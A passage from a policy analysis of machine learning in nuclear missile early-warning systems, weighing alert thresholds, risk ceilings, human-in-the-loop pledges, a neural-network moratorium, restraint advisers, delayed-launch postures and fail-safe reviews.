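One proposed defense is to keep changing the threshold. In Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues' *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021), a defender does this to protect an industrial control system from an attacker who feeds it false sensor readings. The attacker knows the possible thresholds and how often the defender uses each, but not which one is currently set, and gains nothing if the attack sets off the alarm.

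A simplified example shows why choosing the threshold at random can work. Suppose the low threshold causes four false alarms a month and the high one causes 0.4. A small attack does one unit of damage and goes undetected at either threshold. A large attack does four units but goes undetected only at the high one. If the defender always uses the high threshold, the attacker will choose the large attack. If the defender uses the high threshold at random slightly less than a quarter of the time, the large attack does less than one unit of damage on average, so the small one is the better choice. False alarms fall from four a month to about 3.1, and the expected damage is the same as if the defender always used the low threshold.

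The method is poorly suited to strategic missile warning. It works only when detecting an attack defeats it, and a nuclear missile is just as destructive after a radar has detected it. Governments already keep their thresholds secret, so varying them would add protection only if an enemy had stolen the settings or worked them out by probing. Random changes would also move the threshold away from the level that best balances the two kinds of error, and officials would struggle to explain to crews why the standard of evidence for an attack changed from day to day. The idea is more promising for software that looks for intruders in a warning center's computer network, where attackers rely on staying hidden.

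### What machine learning can improve

Despite these limits, machine learning could reduce both kinds of error by raising d′. A model can use dozens of features of a track at once, including combinations that engineers might not think to write into a rule.

SciTec says its software is "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system," but this may not mean a higher d′. Engineers often use "sensitivity" to mean the ability to pick up faint signals, and lowering any detector's threshold increases that ability. To show that d′ has risen, SciTec or the Space Force would have to report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for the old and new software on the same data.

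Fault detection is another promising use. Agahi notes that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. Such software could have flagged the false missile counts of June 1980 within seconds, but a simple rule that compared outgoing messages with the sensor data could have done the same without machine learning.

A fault detector also has a threshold, and its false alarms can cause the warning system to miss an attack. A mass missile attack would produce the most unusual data the system had ever received, so software trained to treat unusual data as a fault might suppress the warning. Labeling the data as suspect and sending them to a person would be safer.

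Time savings are the easiest benefit to demonstrate, because engineers can time the software on any data. But a faster classifier saves only seconds, and crews would probably benefit more from having fewer false tracks, which would leave more time to examine each remaining track. That gain may not last. Northrop's manager told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. If new satellites produced five times as many, a filter that removed 80% of them would leave crews with the same number as before the satellites and filter were introduced.

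## Expert proposals for thresholds and human review

Tests cannot settle where to set a strategic threshold, so governments have to rely partly on expert judgment. Researchers and former officers have proposed several ways to make AI safer in nuclear warning. Some proposals would change the alert threshold, while others would change the detector or the human review, or reduce the harm an error causes. All of them rest on argument, not on trials in a warning center.

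### A ceiling on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that nuclear-armed states keep the probability of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Such a rule sets the required result and lets engineers choose how to achieve it. The commission gives the example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip cord or an automatic device.

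Governments would use event trees to show that they comply with the risk ceiling. Each tree starts with a fault, such as an AI system producing false threat data, and branches at each safeguard. A backup system may correct the data, or operators may check them against the source. The risk from each fault is the probability that it occurs multiplied by the probability that every safeguard then fails. If the total across all faults exceeds the ceiling, the government would have to take AI out of some functions or strengthen the safeguards.

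At a threshold of 4.81, the illustrative machine raises 0.39 false alarms a year. To meet the figure, the later safeguards could let through only one in 3.9 million of them. If the crew, the commander and the president were three independent safeguards, each could let through about one false alarm in 157. A crew could demonstrate this by rejecting about 470 realistic false alarms without a mistake, but a president will not do that many drills. Barrett and colleagues, with almost no evidence to go on, put the average chance that leaders would launch on a false warning in calm times at one in three.

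The independence of the safeguards is even harder to show. If one false alarm in 1,000 came from a fault that got past all three, there would be an accidental launch about every 2,600 years, nearly 4,000 times the permitted rate. By the 3/n rule, testing the whole chain directly against the permitted rate would take 30 million years without an accident.

Saltini and Pan concede that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, and that even the lowest achievable risk may be unacceptable. They think trying is still worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of vaguer promises. That seems right, since drawing the tree would force officials to ask which safeguards share a fault, even if nobody believed the final number.

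The comparison with reactors does not hold for missed detections. A reactor that shuts down unnecessarily loses money but is safe, whereas a warning system that raises no alarm during an attack has failed. The proposed ceiling covers only accidental launches, so a government could meet it by making its warning system so insensitive that it rarely raises an alarm. If every alarm led directly to a launch, the illustrative machine would need a threshold of about 7.26 to comply, and would miss 90% of attacks. The ceiling therefore pushes the threshold up unless officials pair it with a limit on missed attacks.

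Saltini and Pan also suggest a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. This goal is far weaker than the ceiling. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for accidental launch by the United States or Russia, which did not depend on AI, was 0.9% a year, about 90,000 times the ceiling. But the weaker goal is easier to test, because engineers can run the old and new detectors on the same data and compare their errors.

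### Keeping a human in the loop

The best-known proposal is to keep people in control of the decision to launch. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the use of nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

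In his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin shows that a promise to keep a human in "the loop" requires little. He imagines a fully automated chain that takes in satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The chain satisfies the promise because the leader still makes the decision, even though the leader knows only what the AI has reported. Lin adds that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warning data or only the final order. A 2022 American commitment is broader because it promises human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

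The detection calculations support Lin's criticism. In the earlier example, a reviewer with independent evidence was far more useful than one who saw only the machine's verdict, though both arrangements have a human in the loop.

Falcone and colleagues use a fictional scene set in 2028 to show how a human reviewer can keep the same role but lose the ability to check warnings. A sergeant at the Colorado ground station has always checked warnings against his sensor's settings and raw data. New machine learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible to him, and he has less than two minutes to report.

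In a newer agreement, reached in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to the US treasury secretary, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons, but as the secretary described it, it leaves the same gap, since an AI system could still assess the warning with no human check before a leader acted on it.

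In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Washington group, calls the principle necessary but insufficient because governments have agreed on no definitions or means of enforcement. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the group's magazine two months later, calls for agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards".

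In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, retired general Jack Shanahan (2026) thinks AI that shapes what commanders believe may be a larger danger than AI in the launch decision itself. It could shape their beliefs through ordinary intelligence work that no nuclear agreement covers, such as the AI-written report on the Chinese ship's cargo.

To strengthen the review, a promise of human control would have to specify what evidence reviewers see apart from the AI's output, how long they have, and how officials will test whether reviewers catch errors. Without those details, the promise still provides a useful safeguard by ruling out a fully automatic launch, but it changes very little else.

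### A moratorium on neural networks

Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network before a 2023 meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, proposed that all nine nuclear-armed states stop putting neural networks into critical command and warning systems. Neural networks are the type of machine learning behind most recent advances in AI. Saltini argued that nobody can fully trace how such a network reaches its output, that it can give wrong outputs with high confidence, that attackers can corrupt its training data, and that there are too few real events to train it on. The moratorium would not affect older software that follows written rules. It would last until states agreed on robust criteria for using neural networks, or until the networks became much more reliable and easier to interpret.

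A moratorium on neural networks in early warning systems would keep the existing detector, with the errors it already makes, and give up any improvement that neural networks could bring in d′, the measure of how well a detector separates real attacks from false signals. Rule-based software is easier to inspect, but that did not prevent the false alarms of the Cold War. Whether a moratorium would reduce risk depends on how the hit and false-alarm rates of the two kinds of system compare, and no government has published that comparison.

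Lin doubts that states could verify any such agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI development happens indoors. Even inspectors inside a warning center would have to read a computer's code to know what it was doing, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that countries should not rely on mutual promises to give up AI in their nuclear forces.

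Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). It argues that agreements on AI may be more feasible in the nuclear field than elsewhere, because concern about military AI has already produced modest cooperation. But it describes how other forms of cooperation have failed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without consensus. Saltini had hoped that the preparatory meetings for that conference would begin discussion of a moratorium.

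Verification matters less here than in ordinary arms control, where a country that reduces its missile force may be at a disadvantage if its rival cheats. Keeping an unreliable detector out of its own warning system makes a country safer whatever its rival does, so if Saltini is right about the dangers, each state has a selfish reason to wait. The US moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, which Saltini cites as a precedent, began without a binding treaty. The argument is weaker if neural networks would give a country better or faster warning, because waiting would then mean going without that improvement.

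Deciding when to end the moratorium is harder. Requiring proof that a detector worked in a large nuclear attack would make the moratorium permanent. If states instead accepted good results on test launches, developers might meet the condition quickly without addressing Saltini's main worry, an unfamiliar event.

A pause may also come late, since the Space Force has already accepted missile warning software that its developer advertises as using machine learning throughout, although the developer does not specify neural networks. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. A pause would therefore disrupt less now than after several more years of work.

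Saltini's later proposals rely less on a ban. In their 2024 article, Saltini and Pan warn that excluding certain kinds of AI can create a false sense of security, since an exclusion does not guarantee a low risk of accidents. The policy brief *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) calls for thresholds for integration, which are limits on where and how states may use AI and are different from alert thresholds.

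### Judging each use of AI separately

Lin proposes that each government restrain itself one application at a time, rather than follow a general rule. He lists six conditions that make a nuclear application of AI less risky, and argues that an application makes more sense the more of them it meets. He gives predicting when a part will need replacing as an example of a safer application, because a mistake usually causes a minor inconvenience. Recommending a course of action in a crisis is much riskier.

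Missile warning contains uses of both kinds. The table applies Lin's conditions to two of them.

| Lin's condition | Removing false missile tracks | Judging whether the homeland is under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Partly, since removing a real track could cause a miss | No |
| Similar commercial uses exist | Yes, such as finding fires in satellite images | No |
| People have time to review the output | Usually, in peacetime | Hardly any |
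| The correct answer becomes known | Often, since satellites see real launches every week | Only for false alarms so far |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes, if the old software stays in service | Only if crews still assess the sensor data themselves |
| Something can limit the damage of a failure | Yes, if crews can recall removed tracks | Only if no irreversible step follows at once |

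Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a threat.

Lin admits that his conditions have no common scale, so policymakers can only consider them together. Counting how many conditions a use meets could mislead policymakers, because a use that met five but could start a war, with no way to stop it, would still be unacceptable. The list is more useful for ruling out bad uses than for choosing between tolerable ones.

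In November 1979, officers recognized that test data did not show a real attack by using other sensor data, which had not passed through the faulty computer. This contradicts Lin's claim that recognizing the error required someone who could look outside the sensor data. Lin also writes that an AI system combining all early warning data would almost certainly have treated the test data as a real attack, but a system with the same direct feeds as the officers might have noticed the mismatch too.

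Lin also argues that the risk of an AI system depends on the forces it supports. A false warning is more dangerous to a country whose missiles sit in vulnerable silos, because its leaders may feel they have to launch them before they are destroyed. The same detector at the same threshold would be less dangerous in a country that kept its weapons on submarines.

### AI that can only counsel restraint

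Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed an AI adviser that would look for evidence that an alarm was false. He argued that more speed would add little because existing systems already process data quickly, and that leaders instead lack a source of evidence that no attack is under way when everyone fears one. Developers would train the adviser on past false alarms and failures of the warning system.

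This proposal adds a machine reviewer after the alarm. Like a crew that checks only alarms, the reviewer can reduce false alarms but cannot reduce misses, and it may add to them. Sankaran does not discuss the effect on misses.

The table shows the illustrative machine with the adviser added, assuming that the adviser has independent evidence and dismisses 90% of false alarms and 2% of true ones, and that a false alarm is a thousandth as bad as a miss.

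| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, threshold 4.81 | 0.39 | 12% |
| Adviser added, threshold unchanged | 0.04 | 14% |
| Adviser added, threshold lowered to 4.43 | 0.25 | 8% |

With the threshold unchanged, the adviser removes nine in ten false alarms but slightly increases misses. If the operator also lowers the machine's threshold, the pair produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the machine alone. An AI system that only advises restraint can therefore help detect more attacks, but only if officials let the first detector raise alarms more readily because the adviser is there.

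These results assume a good adviser, and past false alarms would not be enough to train one. Only about half a dozen nuclear false alarms are well documented, and they have little in common. There are no true alarms of an attack on the homeland, so a model could score perfectly by calling every alarm false. Developers would have to add simulated attacks, which have the weaknesses already described.

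Another difficulty is that an AI adviser may have no false signal to find, as in one of Sankaran's own cases. During a NATO exercise in 1983, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and the American general Leonard Perroots recommended no increase in US readiness. The Soviet alert was real, and the uncertainty was about the reason for it. Restraint turned out well partly by luck, and a presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

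If an adviser produces a persuasive case against every alarm, leaders learn nothing from hearing one. It would need to report when it had looked for a fault and found none, which would in effect strengthen the alarm. Rushed people also tend to defer to machines, so a confident message that an alarm was false could be as hard to resist as a confident warning.

The adviser is probably best used just before an irreversible step, where a false alarm does the most harm. It would be poorly suited to screening alarms that send people to shelters.

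### Deciding under attack

Falcone and colleagues would keep the detector as it is and reduce the harm its mistakes can cause. Since 1979 the United States has kept the option of launching under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. Falcone and colleagues favor "decide under attack", a posture that James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, proposed. On receiving a warning, the president could order a strike that the forces would carry out only after a delay. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false. If it proved true, the strike would go ahead even if the president had been killed or had lost contact with the forces.

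The delay gives officials time to collect more sensor data or find out whether any warheads have landed. It also removes a reason to hurry, because a president who fears dying before giving the order can give it and keep checking.

A lower threshold is justified when false alarms do less harm. Suppose that a mistaken launch and a failure to respond are equally bad, and that every alarm from the illustrative machine leads to a launch order.

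| | Threshold | Attacks missed | Mistaken orders | Mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate launch | 5.96 | 48.5% | One in 1,500 years | One in 1,500 years |
| Delayed launch, cancellation fails once in 100 | 5.20 | 21% | One in 19 years | One in 1,900 years |
| Same threshold, but cancellation fails once in 10 | 5.20 | 21% | One in 19 years | One in 190 years |

If cancellation is reliable, the delay cuts misses by more than half and makes mistaken launches slightly rarer. But presidents would give about 80 times as many mistaken orders, and safety would depend on canceling them. Falcone and colleagues recognize that an enemy might fake an attack on several systems and then cut communications. They reply that the delay would leave time to use other channels, which a false attack would not have destroyed. That is plausible, but nobody outside government can check how often a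 cancellation would fail.

A delayed order could instead lapse unless someone confirmed it. This would prevent an accidental launch if communications failed, but an enemy who killed the president and cut communications could escape retaliation. Like setting an alert threshold, choosing the default at this last step means weighing the risk of acting in error against the risk of failing to respond to a real attack.

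Supporters of keeping launch under attack argue that it strengthens deterrence. American planners adopted it because they feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy the country's land-based missiles and command posts and leave it unable to respond. An enemy has less to gain from attacking missiles that it expects to be launched before they are hit. Keeping the option also doesn't oblige a president to use it.

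Falcone and colleagues answer both points. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike. They also cite an analysis finding that the US would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack, because many Russian silos would be empty. On choice, they argue that just having the option pressures the president to use it before it expires.

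Their case is stronger for a submarine attack, in which Marsh's timeline leaves the president three minutes at most and sometimes none, so the US would lose little by giving up an option it could barely use. The case is less certain for a large attack by land-based missiles, because the estimate of surviving missiles depends on the attacker's numbers and accuracy, and the US now has to consider China's growing force as well as Russia's. US submarines at sea are a stronger argument for delay, since they do not have to fire before the warheads land. Kimball also urges nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation.

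### Visible and reversible responses

Most responses to a warning come long before a launch order. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua worries that AI will speed up warnings more than understanding. Sensors can detect unusual activity in seconds, but working out what an opponent intends takes longer. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether China was sending a political message or preparing for war.

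Leaders often act before they know whether a warning is correct. A precaution can seem justified even on weak evidence, but the opponent may react to it, and the precautions may then cause a crisis. Phua suggests asking four questions before acting on an AI-enabled warning. The table applies these questions to responses that a warning center or government might consider.

| Response | Visible to others? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows later options? |
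|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking another sensor crew to check | No | Yes | No | No |
| Starting bomber engines | Possibly | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Sending bombers into the air | Yes | Yes | Few | Somewhat, as they must land and refuel |
| Promising allies support | Often | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Launching missiles | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Decision theory already gives each response its own threshold. Phua's questions help officials estimate the harm from a false alarm, and the question about visibility covers a harm they could easily overlook. Bombers can return to base, but by then the other side may have seen them and raised its own alert. The proposal would leave the detector unchanged and raise the threshold for visible steps relative to hidden ones.

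Phua concedes that delay can be dangerous in some crises. A government may also want its response to be seen, as when it disperses its forces openly to show an attacker that surprise has failed. The difference between hidden and visible steps may also shrink, because an opponent with better sensors and AI could notice extra staff arriving at a command post. Officials would have to judge visibility by what the opponent can currently detect.

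The four questions do not yield a number, so two officials could answer them identically and still disagree about whether to act. They are most useful in advance, when planners can sort responses into groups and decide how much evidence each group needs, because a crew with two minutes to report a warning has no time to discuss alliance commitments.

### Fail-safe reviews

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear-armed state should conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent, periodic reviews of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use.

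Williams thinks that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She adds that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise and access to software that commercial firms own.

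Human review in a warning center checks individual alarms, whereas a fail-safe review checks the system that produces and handles them. A fail-safe review does not itself change the threshold, the detector or the consequences of an error, but it could find problems in all of them. Reviewers with access to secret data could look for faults that affect both the detector and the crew, or find out whether crews have been muting alarms. Outsiders cannot make these checks, and the other proposals depend on them. An event tree, for example, is only as accurate as its makers' knowledge of which safeguards can fail together.

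Periodic reviews may not keep up with the software. If developers deliver a major update every six months, a year-long review will describe a detector that is no longer in use. Governments could require a smaller review before each update, but this would slow improvements and repairs.

A review can also identify a danger that nobody fixes. A review before the false alarm of November 1979 would probably have recommended a separate test computer, which officials had already refused NORAD. The review would have helped only if someone had then been required to buy the computer.
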